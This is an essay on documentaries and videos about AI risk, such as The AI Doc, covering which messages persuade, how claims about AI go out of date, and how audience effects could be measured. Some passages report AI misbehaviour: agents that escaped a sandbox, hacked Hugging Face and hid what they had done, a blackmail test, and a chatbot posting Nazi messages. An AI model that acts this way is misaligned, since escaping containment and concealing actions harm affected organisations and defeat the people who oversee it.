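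The question about having children gets people to say what their beliefs mean for an ordinary life, but it doesn't reliably show how likely they think extinction is, because the answer also depends on their values. Zvi takes extinction risk very seriously and still sides with the optimists on having children, because he thinks children are far better off with whatever time they get than never existing. Someone else might decide against having children at a 5% risk. Roher could have learned more by asking after each answer, "How likely do you think it is that my son will reach 18?"

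TheWrap's critic argues that the frame makes the film self-centred. Roher keeps cutting back to his own face and uses an emotional voice-over, so the film seems to be about "assuaging his anxieties". The critic points out that AI already affects nearly everyone in the audience or soon will. Experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues partly support this complaint, because people felt closer to a risk when the story was about their own lives. But a cinema film can't be about every viewer, and many parents can imagine their own child in place of Roher's. The frame probably does less for viewers whose main worry is their job.

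A more serious objection is that after the warnings, Roher looks for comfort instead of the truth. He asks whether he can find a way to be an optimist. Zvi, who admires the film, writes that this part "is not a quest for truth" but an attempt to stop panicking whatever the truth may be. This gives Roher a motive to accept weak answers when viewers most need him to question them.

Zvi defends Roher by saying he doesn't hide any of this. Roher says on screen that he wants reassurance, and the film's title presents it as an account of how he became an "apocaloptimist", not as proof that he was right to become one. Zvi thinks the film's larger message is that many people choose to believe false things about AI to feel all right. At least one viewer wasn't reassured. Zvi reports that the writer Aella left angry with the optimists for making no arguments.

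Roher's openness about his motives is a good defense against any charge that he deceived the audience about them. It does less to help viewers who are as frightened as he is and want the same comfort. Zvi and Aella knew the debate well enough to notice that the optimists hadn't answered the warnings, but many newcomers won't notice this. A line of narration such as "I felt better, but nobody had told me why Yudkowsky was wrong" would have helped them.

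### Do jobs and children move people more than extinction?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* contains the best-known comparison of themes for messages about AI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They then surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

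Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did very well, and their scores varied the least. Existential risk scored lowest on average. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They acknowledge that they took these explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence for applying them to AI.

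Forcing people to choose makes it easier to separate messages they might all rate highly, but it gives only a ranking. The lowest-scoring theme could still persuade people. In Johanna's experiment, articles about extinction increased support for regulation compared with reading nothing. The survey also didn't record whether anyone signed a petition. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected this concern with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

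Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a subject. One line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the average for mental health. And the test compared short statements, so it can't show how people would respond to a film that has time to explain the danger.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public. They take extinction risk seriously, and hope that anger about present harms will lead to testing, audits and liability rules that also reduce that risk. Their results are useful to a campaigner choosing a slogan, but a film-maker who wants to explain extinction risk shouldn't switch to unemployment just because it attracts more signatures.

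Public opinion has also changed since the test. Surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory found that the share of Americans who name AI unprompted as a possible cause of human extinction has risen from 7% in early 2023 to 34%. But a poll by The Argument found that a quarter of voters thought humanity could go extinct and still didn't rank AI as an important issue.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) partly contradicts the advice to avoid talking about catastrophe. In focus groups in July and August, conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions to a script. In the July script, the argument for worrying about catastrophic risks was that Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

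For August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the script, an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and used deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to participants, including conservatives.

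This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Engagious gives no figures for the change, and it also altered other parts of the script, dropping one argument and adding an admission that the subject sounds like science fiction. Participants had also supported the proposed rules in July whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The script began with jobs, privacy and harm to children before larger dangers, so it also used the themes that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend.

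Both tests support using a concrete example. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as having changed public opinion about an enormous threat. They argue that it worked because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. Until recently, films about losing control of AI had no comparable real event to show.

Describing AI in human-like terms seems to matter much less, at least in the short term. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared 718 Americans who read neutral articles with or without such descriptions. One version said that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The evidence favoured no meaningful difference on 12 of 13 measures of opinion.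 In a separate group of 97, people who read warnings of catastrophe became more negative about AI's effect on society. Removing human-like wording is therefore unlikely to make a frightening scene much less frightening, though repeated exposure to such wording might still have an effect, and film-makers have other reasons to describe AI accurately.

Roher left out the circumstances of the blackmail test when he discussed it. A film-maker who uses the Hugging Face incident needs to include the circumstances of that incident. If the scene is still alarming with those facts included, viewers have good reason to be alarmed.

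## Keeping a work accurate while AI changes

A film-maker can check every claim, include all the relevant context and still mislead viewers, because AI changes between the interview and the screening. TechRepublic quotes Tristan Harris as saying in *The AI Doc* that any example in the film "will look absolutely clumsy by the time the movie comes out."

### From the first email to Netflix

The producers hoped to finish *The AI Doc* in about a year. According to Newsday, Ted Tremper sent his first interview requests three weeks after the March 2023 Oscars. Netflix added the film on 15 September 2026, almost three and a half years later.

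The company leaders took a long time to agree to be filmed. The film's editors, Daysha Broadway and Davis Coombe, described how this affected their work in the interview series Art of the Cut. Broadway began cutting as soon as the team had filmed its first interview. The team still hadn't filmed the chief executives when Coombe joined, for about 15 months. The team returned to many of its main interviewees several times, but the cinematographer says in Film Obsessive's *DP Lowell A. Meyer on The AI Doc* that they couldn't do this with Altman.

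Altman's interview is therefore a good point from which to measure the delay. It took place no later than February 2025, judging by what he says about his unborn child. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI into a single capabilities index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the delay looks like this:

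| Release | Date | Months since Altman's interview (minimum) | Rise in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundance premiere | 27 January 2026 | 11 | 13 points |
| American cinemas | 27 March 2026 | 13 | 15 points |
| Digital rental | 14 April 2026 | 14 | 16 points |
| Peacock | 15 May 2026 | 15 | 17 points |
| Netflix | 15 September 2026 | 19 | 22 points |

For comparison, "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026" reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, five points above the previous best. When someone watched the film on Netflix in September, more than four improvements of that size had happened since Altman was filmed. Netflix has the film in the United States for ten months, according to *Sundance Documentary ‘The AI Doc’* (Moore, 2026). If the trend continues, the gap between filming and viewing will be about 33 points when that period ends in July 2027.

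The index is only a rough guide to how outdated a film is. Altman's "You shouldn't" is as useful to viewers in 2026 as it was in 2025, but a remark about what AI can't do might be wrong within weeks.

Online videos have much less of this problem at first. 80,000 Hours made its first long video in about nine weeks, and over nine to eleven weeks the index would rise by only two or three points. Television can be almost as quick. *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents' Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026) describes a 27-minute Netflix documentary about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The film premiered on 12 October, between ten and fifteen weeks after the attack. Its makers interviewed Hugging Face's chief executive and a researcher who had investigated the attack, so working fast doesn't rule out good access. But Netflix's list of interviewees includes nobody who still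 worked at OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack.

Releasing a work quickly helps only the people who watch it soon after release. The first AI in Context video gained more than a million views between December 2025 and March 2026, months after it came out, and YouTube can keep recommending it for years.

### What goes out of date first

The makers of *The AI Doc* saw the problem early. Daniel Kwan told Focus Features that they couldn't make a film only about what AI can do, so they looked at the economic, political and ideological forces driving companies to release it so fast. In *Could AI Make This Documentary?*, Bui reports that Charlie Tyrell said they aimed to find an "evergreen version" of the story. Tyrell acknowledged that the film would have looked very different a year earlier or later.

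The editors still had to discard a lot of material. One early opening showed Roher asking ChatGPT for a picture of a "poop monster" and becoming surprised, confused and then terrified. By the time they settled on an opening, Coombe felt the scene was no longer interesting because "Everybody has done that." Other facts that had seemed vital to explain were by then familiar to most people.

The parts of a work about AI go out of date at different speeds. From fastest to slowest, the usual order is:

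- **Demonstrations.** In POV Magazine's *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis*, Tyrell recalls the dreamlike or nightmarish pictures that AI produced in September 2023. By 2026, it rarely gave anyone a sixth finger.
- **Company rankings.** Six days after reporting Claude Fable 5.2's record, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.
- **Forecasts.** These last until their date passes or the forecaster has a change of mind.
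- **Incentives.** Companies race because being first pays, and that will remain true until a law or the market changes it.
- **History and the structure of an argument.** New evidence can change how people interpret an old event or how likely they think a premise is, but a viewer can still follow the account.

Roher might put forecasts lower on the list. He told POV Magazine that experts had warned him early on to expect job losses and political arguments about surveillance and autonomous weapons within two years. He said these now dominate the headlines "almost like clockwork." But people remember forecasts that came true more easily than those that didn't, and the ones he cited were very broad. A forecast that "people will lose jobs" stays accurate for longer than one that "a tenth of office workers will lose their jobs by 2026", but viewers learn much less from it.

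### "Do You Trust This Computer?" after eight years

Chris Paine's 2018 film is old enough to test this order. Vice's review describes several of its claims, some of which have held up much better than others.

Paine ends with a message calling AI "a multibillion dollar industry with almost no regulations." The claim about regulation is out of date, because the European Union and California now have laws aimed specifically at AI, though American companies still don't need a licence to release a model. "Multibillion" is now an understatement, since Bui writes that spending on AI runs into trillions. Paine could have kept the message accurate by adding "in 2018".

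Sean Gourley, the head of the AI company Primer, tells Paine that AI will displace millions of workers. This sounds more plausible now that AI often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As Vice reports it, though, the claim has no deadline, so no year's employment figures could prove him wrong.

Later events have supported Paine's warning about autonomous weapons. In 2021, United Nations investigators reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. For the war in Ukraine, manufacturers have since sold drones with software that can steer them to a target after they lose their signal.

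**Elections.** Paine looks at how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used AI to manipulate voters in 2016. This example has become weaker, because Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and widely available technology. But newer research supports the general warning, with "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) finding that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters.

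Vice calls the cast of Paine's film a who's who of AI and lists the lead developer of IBM's Watson near the top. Watson was famous for winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but a newcomer watching the film in 2026 would get a misleading idea of which companies lead AI.

The ranking of companies and the description of the law dated badly, as expected, while the warnings survived partly because they were broad. Paine's best example was probably Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that began posting Nazi messages within a day of its release in 2016. Valerie Veatch used the same case near the start of *Ghost in the Machine*, eight years after Paine did. Tay became more useful to film-makers after Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, because viewers could see that the problem had returned.

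### Claims about what AI can't do

Vice's reviewer wrote that the one thing AI couldn't yet develop on its own was will, or the ability to set goals for itself. OpenAI chose the tasks for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the agents themselves decided to break in and hide what they had done. The reviewer could still say that AI hasn't chosen its own ultimate purpose, but viewers who took him to mean that AI only does what people tell it to do would now be wrong.

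More recent dismissals have become outdated faster. In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested "reasoning" models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The models' accuracy collapsed once the puzzles became hard enough, and the researchers suggested that this approach to AI might face a fundamental barrier.

Seventeen months later the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. He found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026), and a computer has checked every step. Apple's results may still be accurate for the models it tested. But a film-maker who used them in 2025 to argue that AI can't reason would have released a false claim if the film had taken as long to reach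 Netflix as Roher's did after his interview with Altman.

On 31 January 2026, Muldowney and Bender dismissed the technology that doomers and boosters expect as "imaginary tech". By December, AI had solved several famous open problems in mathematics and computer science. None of these systems has ended scarcity or wiped out humanity, so the most extreme predictions are still unproven, but "imaginary" poorly describes technology that was improving this quickly.

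Their point that image generators depend on existing pictures is still true. It describes how people make the technology, so better image generators don't make it wrong.

Sceptical claims about motives and money are harder to settle. On 26 June 2026, Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026) featured Cal Newport, a computer scientist who calls the industry's warnings of catastrophe misleading. The attack on Hugging Face came the next month, and anyone who had concluded from his interview that the warnings were baseless had to reconsider. Newport may still be right that executives exaggerate.

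In Democracy Now!'s *How to Think About AI*, the writer Cory Doctorow says that AI has "bad unit economics", meaning roughly that each sale costs too much for what it earns. Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter..." (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. The company made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. A film-maker could use the two quarters to support opposite conclusions, though neither result shows what the company earns on each sale. The narrator would need to say which quarter the figures cover and what they leave out.

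Some sceptical complaints are still partly right. Tyrell, for example, worries about how confidently AI states things it has mixed up. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly in a test of factual knowledge. The firm's October figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%. The warning that AI makes things up is therefore still fair, but it applies much more to some systems than to others.

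A cautious forecast can still be wrong. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of predictions and found that experienced forecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Todd was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most people, but he had predicted a score of only 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

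Editors need to treat "AI will never do this" as sceptically as "AI will kill us by 2030". A simple correction is to name the system and the date, as in "In June 2025, these models failed at this puzzle."

### Does historical context expire?

An InSession Film headline called *Ghost in the Machine* "already behind the times" when it premiered in January 2026. Muldowney and Bender found this hilarious, since Veatch's film is largely about the past. They replied that historical context still matters when companies change their marketing strategy. In their view, critics who want a film to discuss the latest buzzwords are letting the companies decide what is relevant.

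The history in Veatch's film does not go out of date. The film reached public television in September, almost eight months after Sundance, and the link between early statistics and eugenics was still true. But Veatch also covers data centres and working conditions, which change, and she rejects the idea that a computer can think. History can't keep that last claim up to date, because whether it is true depends on what engineers build.

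TheWrap's critic made the same complaint about *The AI Doc*, saying that it couldn't keep up with AI's effects today and regretting that it missed a United Nations announcement about "global water bankruptcy" from the week before his review. No feature film could be that current. Nonfics took the opposite view, arguing that the film won't become dated because it is really about how to face any worrying issue, not about AI. That argument holds for the story of Roher's anxiety, but not for the opening primer, which people watch to learn about AI.

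### The moving date in "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" appeared in April 2025, and its authors have since moved their forecasts both later and earlier. In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and forecast AGI around 2030. Before the group's latest update, even the author who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

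"Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026) then sharply shortened the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Its authors all now think such AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

This makes it hard to keep a video about the scenario accurate. For much of 2026, its authors expected a later date than the one in the scenario, but in November they moved closer to it again. A producer who had added a correction in the spring saying that the authors now expected slower progress would have had to remove it in the autumn.

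The new forecast doesn't show that the videos were right, because the event hasn't happened yet. The authors' estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, so a narrator who said that they all expect this would be wrong about at least one of them. And if campaigners persuade governments to slow AI down, the forecast could turn out wrong even if the reasoning behind it was sound.

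A video about the scenario would go out of date more slowly if the presenter said when the authors wrote it, gave their range of forecasts and linked to the latest one. The presenter could also spend more time on how AI might speed up its own development, because that part of the argument is worth understanding whether the speed-up happens in 2027 or 2032.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest way to keep a documentary accurate as AI changes is to put dates on screen. Captions could give the month of each interview and the name and version of any AI system demonstrated. Adding these captions would take an editor a few hours, though a distributor may worry that old dates make a new film look stale.

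Dates would be especially useful where a film combines material from different times. According to Film Obsessive, Roher sometimes recorded a follow-up question after an interview with someone like Altman, when the team couldn't film that person again. Viewers can't tell that the question and the answer are months apart.

**A companion page** can be updated at any time, and the Center for Humane Technology already has one for *The AI Doc*. It could easily list the film's main factual claims, each with a date and a note on what has changed. But many viewers would never open the page, and someone would have to keep it current for as long as the film is available, which now means at least until July 2027.

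**A revised edition** reaches people who watch or read the work later. Publishers can correct a book at its next printing, as Karen Hao asked hers to do, but copies already sold stay uncorrected. YouTube doesn't let a channel replace a published video at the same address, so a new version starts with no views.

Revising a feature takes much more work. Coombe told Art of the Cut that a day with the animation camera produced less than a second of film, not counting the time spent building sets and puppets, so the editors reused some animation from deleted scenes. One mountain, originally "Bullshit Mountain", became the one Roher climbs to reach the chief executives.

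Adding a new title card at the end of a film costs far less than adding a new scene. *The AI Doc* had four releases after its premiere, and the makers could have updated a card for each.

Durable examples save money later, but a film-maker who avoids everything that might date will make a vague film. Viewers need to know what AI can do, and any description of that will go out of date. A good compromise is to compare two dates. Tyrell's pictures of six-fingered people from 2023, shown beside a picture from 2026, would still show viewers in 2028 how fast image generators improved over those three years.

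A narrator's conclusions can also become outdated. In October 2026, three weeks after the film arrived on Netflix, Roher told Democracy Now! that he was "really scared" and struggling to stop thinking about what he had learned. The programme noted that hacks and other incidents since the film's release had further alarmed people who study AI. Netflix viewers that month still saw Roher become an "apocaloptimist" in the film, and a sentence on a closing card could have told them how he felt now.

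## Measuring what audiences learn and do

Viewers can watch an accurate, up-to-date film and learn nothing from it. Makers and distributors usually announce how many people watched a work because those figures are easy to collect. Finding out what viewers learned or did takes much more effort.

### Five outcomes

A work about AI risk can succeed in at least five ways, and each needs different evidence:

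| Outcome | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many people started watching | Tickets or views |
| Attention | How much of it they watched | Hours watched and the share who finished |
| Knowledge | Whether they can explain something they couldn't explain before | A test, which similar people who didn't watch also take |
| Attitude | Whether they worry more or support a policy more | The same questions for viewers and a comparison group, repeated weeks later |
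| Action | Whether they do something they wouldn't otherwise have done | A count of emails, sign-ups or donations, set against people who didn't watch |

The last three need a comparison because people choose what to watch. Someone who buys a ticket for a film about whether AI will end the world is probably more worried about it than most people. Before anyone spoke at the Harvard event, the audience was far more worried than most researchers, so an exit survey alone would have made the speakers look extremely persuasive.

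Random assignment solves this problem. A researcher could recruit 2,000 people, randomly choose half to watch *The AI Doc* and show the others a documentary about something else, then ask everyone the same questions that evening and a month later. The two groups should start out much alike because they were chosen at random. The researcher would have to include people who gave up halfway in the results, since those who finish a film are more likely to have agreed with it.

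Researchers also need to test knowledge separately, because a film could leave viewers more worried but no better able to explain how AI could cause harm.

### How many people saw "The AI Doc"

According to The Numbers, a website that tracks box-office takings, *The AI Doc* opened in 786 American cinemas and took $646,020 in its first weekend. Takings fell by 61% the next weekend, and the total after two weeks was $1,271,825. If that represents about 100,000 tickets, each cinema sold about 127 on average.

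When *The AI Doc* reached Netflix, the Center for Humane Technology wrote that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it. That figure measures access rather than viewing. Netflix publishes a weekly list of its ten most-watched English-language films worldwide, which appears in The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026). *The AI Doc* wasn't on the list in its first week, when *Shrek* came tenth with 2.2 million views, or in its second, when the tenth film had 2.5 million.

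Documentaries can reach far larger audiences than that. TheWrap's *'The Crash' Erupts on Netflix With 27.6 Million Views* reports that the film drew those views in a single week in May 2026.

Missing the top ten is still weak evidence that few people watched. The list covers the whole world, while the September release that Moore reported was for the United States. Netflix also counts views differently from YouTube. It divides total hours watched by the film's length, so two people who each watch half count as one view. For a 104-minute film, 2.2 million views would mean about 3.8 million hours.

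Hours watched are a fairer way to compare the film with the "AI 2027" video by 80,000 Hours. If everyone with a ticket stayed to the end, cinema audiences watched *The AI Doc* for about 173,000 hours. People had watched the video for about 1.4 million hours by December 2025, about eight times as long. But the film could have been watched for more than twice the video's total in its first week on Netflix without reaching the top ten.

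### What an hour of viewing is worth

The "AI 2027" video is a useful example because its makers published their costs as well as their audience. The figures in Chana Messinger's *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025) allow two simple calculations:

- 1.4 million hours ÷ 8.9 million views = about 9 minutes a view
- $160,000 in costs ÷ 1.4 million hours = about $0.11 an hour

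By the team's own calculation, its second video, about "MechaHitler", cost $0.39 an hour. Both videos look very cheap, but these figures measure only attention.

The 80,000 Hours team tried to compare an hour spent watching its videos with an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people the charity wants to reach, and they may be less engaged, but many of them would never have found the website. Messinger reports that reasonable estimates of the value of a viewing hour range from 1/3 to 1/300 of the value of a reading hour.

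| Value of a viewing hour | Equivalent reading hours | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 of a reading hour | about 467,000 | about $0.34 |
| 1/300 of a reading hour | about 4,700 | about $34 |

Messinger says even the lower value compares well with other programmes the charity considers worthwhile. But the estimate varies a hundredfold depending on a number nobody has measured. The budget matters far less, because even the $126,000 that *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, 2025) gives as the cost of the same video would make each hour only about a fifth cheaper.

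The team admits it doesn't have good data on who watches or whether watching changes anyone's behaviour. It wants viewers to do something with what they have learned, but isn't sure what. Stien, a reader who works on evaluating animal charities, asked what the team was trying to achieve, and noted that animal campaigners also keep asking for more documentaries without clear evidence that these are a cost-effective way to help animals. Messinger replied in January 2026 that the team had no final measure of success yet, and called this its biggest open question.

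### The "quality-adjusted viewer minute"

Abramovitch and Chen wanted donors to be able to compare videos about AI safety in the way that some charities compare health programmes. They proposed this formula:

**Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm**

The first three terms give the total minutes that people watched. The other three are weights that the person doing the comparison chooses:

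- **Qa, audience quality**, is 1 for an average person anywhere in the world and higher for someone with more influence. Abramovitch and Chen suggest that it could be as high as a billion for a video watched only by the American president.
- **Qf, fidelity**, measures how well the video conveys an important message. The average video by Robert Miles, a long-standing YouTuber on AI safety, scores 1.
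- **Qm, alignment of the message**, runs from 1, for the message you most want viewers to hear, to −1 for its exact opposite.

Dividing the result by the cost gives a score per dollar. The "AI 2027" video's 1.4 million hours are 84 million minutes, or 525 minutes per dollar of its $160,000 cost. If a donor sets Qa at 4, Qf at 0.5 and Qm at 1, the score is 1,050. Another donor might accept the first two weights but think the video misleads people and set Qm at −0.5, which would make the score −525.

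Creators disputed the weights and the data almost at once. Michaël Trazzi, whose TikTok channel had received a low score, said its viewing time was wrong by a factor of ten and its cost was too high. With his numbers, the channel scored 389 per dollar instead of 18. Abramovitch defended the higher cost because it included unpaid work. He had raised the audience weight for Miles after asking roughly 50 people to name makers of AI safety videos. Most respondents were at social gatherings around San Francisco, so their answers may mainly show who is popular in that community.

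Another objection is that the formula treats every minute equally. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi quotes Michael Dickens, who suspects that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. Abramovitch answers that hardly anyone acts because of a one-minute clip, while a long podcast or a book may change someone's career. Both could be right if people need several minutes to understand an argument but gain little from hearing it again.

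Trazzi thinks that people who want viewers to act should count the actions viewers take. His best example is a video by the YouTube channel Siliconversations, which asked viewers to email their political representatives with a tool that takes 17 seconds. It led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or at least one per 40 views. He believes that a collaboration between the channel Rational Animations and the campaign group ControlAI, which made the tool, produced far fewer emails from 1.4 million views. This may be because Siliconversations devoted its whole video to the request.

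For a campaigner, counting emails to representatives is clearly better than counting minutes watched, but it still doesn't show the video's full effect. Some people might have written anyway, and a representative may ignore 2,000 identical messages. It is also a poor measure for a film meant to help people understand AI and reach their own conclusions.

A more basic problem with using the formula to measure education is that none of its terms requires asking viewers what they learned. A donor chooses Qf by judging how clearly the video explains something, so a donor who shares the video's mistake would give a high score to a clear but false explanation, like the one in the physics video. Anyone using the formula to judge a documentary would need to add the results of a knowledge test.

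### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the critics' complaint about distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

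Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to see either no headlines or one of three sets of five headlines, each with a short opening text. One set warned of catastrophe, another described present harms such as bias, and the third promoted the benefits of AI. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone between newspapers wouldn't affect the results.

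Warnings of catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms didn't fall. In the first experiment, the warnings slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause such harms, by 0.18 points. Participants in the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

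One result in the second experiment fits the critics' argument. People who saw the warnings rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi planned to test 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and at the usual threshold three or four of those would look like real effects by chance alone. After adjusting for this, the result fell just short of statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, people who saw the warnings rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The lower rating in the second experiment was therefore probably due to chance, though a small effect remains possible.

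This is good evidence about how ordinary people react to a few headlines, but it can't show the effect of a 104-minute film or of years of similar headlines. The participants also had no reason to choose between risks, since they could give two risks a high score.

Lawmakers and funders do have to choose between risks, because a committee that holds a hearing on extinction may have no time that month for one on deepfakes, and a foundation that funds work on one risk has less money for others. Testing whether talk of extinction distracts them would mean comparing records of hearings, bills and grants from before and after they took up the subject. Hoes qualified her claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones.

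Researchers can also survey officials directly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* uses surveys from 2022 and 2023 and treats policymakers as a separate audience from the public. Repeating such a survey could show whether officials' views change, but researchers would need voting and spending records to see whether their priorities change.

### What a before-and-after study can show

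Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory ran an early study of real articles and videos about extinction. She surveyed 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands, in ten groups of 50. Before and after seeing an article or video, each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

She also asked people to list events that could cause human extinction. Afterwards, an average of 40% of each group added AI or moved it higher, with a range of 26% to 64% across groups. Videos raised people's estimates by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did, but one reader of the study noticed that longer items seemed to have larger effects, so the difference may be due to length rather than format.

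Everyone who answered the questions twice saw an item about AI in between, so Georgiadis had no comparison group. The item may well have caused most of the rise, since little else was likely to change people's minds in a few minutes. But people who have just watched a video about AI and extinction can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Some will also name AI the second time because it is fresh in their minds, even if they aren't convinced. A comparison group that watched a video about volcanoes, for example, would have shown how much answers shift just because a researcher asks again.

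The study also had no follow-up, so we don't know how long the rise lasted. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of measured effects persisted. If half of this rise lasted, the average would be about 17%, but that is a guess based on other studies.

A commenter warned that people on Prolific, the website that supplied the participants, are unusually liberal and well educated. Hoes and Gilardi used the same website but balanced their samples for ideology and gender. The observatory wants more people to know about extinction risk, so it has a stake in the result. The 6.8-point rise gives film-makers a reason to run a better study. A better model for that study is the Oxford experiment with hopeful and frightening articles, which did include people who read nothing.

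### What earlier issue films achieved

Campaigners often cite films said to have changed history. In Netflix Junkie's *The Next 'Social Dilemma'?* (2026), Tristan Harris compared his hopes for *The AI Doc* to *The Day After* and argued that change requires global public pressure. Trippenbach and colleagues write that *The Day After*, *An Inconvenient Truth* and several other films "have proven successful" in making people care about an issue and mobilising them. Research on *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 film about climate change, supports only part of this claim.

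The psychologist Jessica Nolan studied viewers of the climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*. After seeing the film, they knew more, worried more and were more willing to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions ("'An Inconvenient Truth' Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases," 2010). But in a second study, she found that this willingness did not necessarily lead to action a month later.

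In "The Al Gore Effect" (2011), the economist Grant Jacobsen used purchases of carbon offsets, rather than survey answers, to measure how people responded to *An Inconvenient Truth*. Carbon offsets are payments to reduce emissions somewhere else. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by 50% in areas within ten miles of a place showing it, relative to areas further away. Purchases in the two groups of areas had followed similar patterns at other times, which makes the film a likely cause. Jacobsen found little evidence that people who bought an offset because of the film bought another a year later.

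According to these studies, a film can teach people something and even get some of them to spend money, but the behaviour may not last. Unlike Roher, Gore also had a remedy that viewers could use on their own.

Researchers could apply Jacobsen's method to *The AI Doc* by comparing petition signatures or campaign sign-ups near the 786 cinemas that showed it with those elsewhere. But *An Inconvenient Truth* took about $24 million in American cinemas, roughly 19 times as much as *The AI Doc*. The newer film sold an average of 127 tickets per cinema, so even a strong effect on viewers might be too small to detect in local figures.

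About 100 million Americans watched the film *The Day After* in November 1983. As evidence of its influence, Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 1989 study of attitudes related to nuclear war by the psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak. A study of attitudes can't show that a film changed policy. The most famous evidence for that is the diary of President Ronald Reagan, who saw the film before the public did and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed".

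Reagan also wrote in his diary that America must do all it could to have a deterrent, which was already his policy. He signed a treaty to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles in 1987, four years after the film, when the Soviet Union had a new leader. The anti-nuclear movement was already huge before the film, and drew about a million people to a rally in New York in June 1982. The diary is good evidence that the film affected Reagan, but it doesn't show that the treaty depended on the film.

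It is also hard to tell how much *The Social Dilemma*, Harris's earlier film, contributed to later lawsuits or laws on social media. The film came out in September 2020, and a year later the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen released internal documents about harm to teenagers. Both may have contributed, and the film may have prepared some people to take her documents seriously.

Harris's own theory also suggests measuring more than public opinion. He told Democracy Now! that the race to build AI will change once "the fear of all of us losing" outweighs the fear of losing to a competitor. In that account, the fears of company and government leaders matter most, so a film's success with the public may not match its influence on the race.

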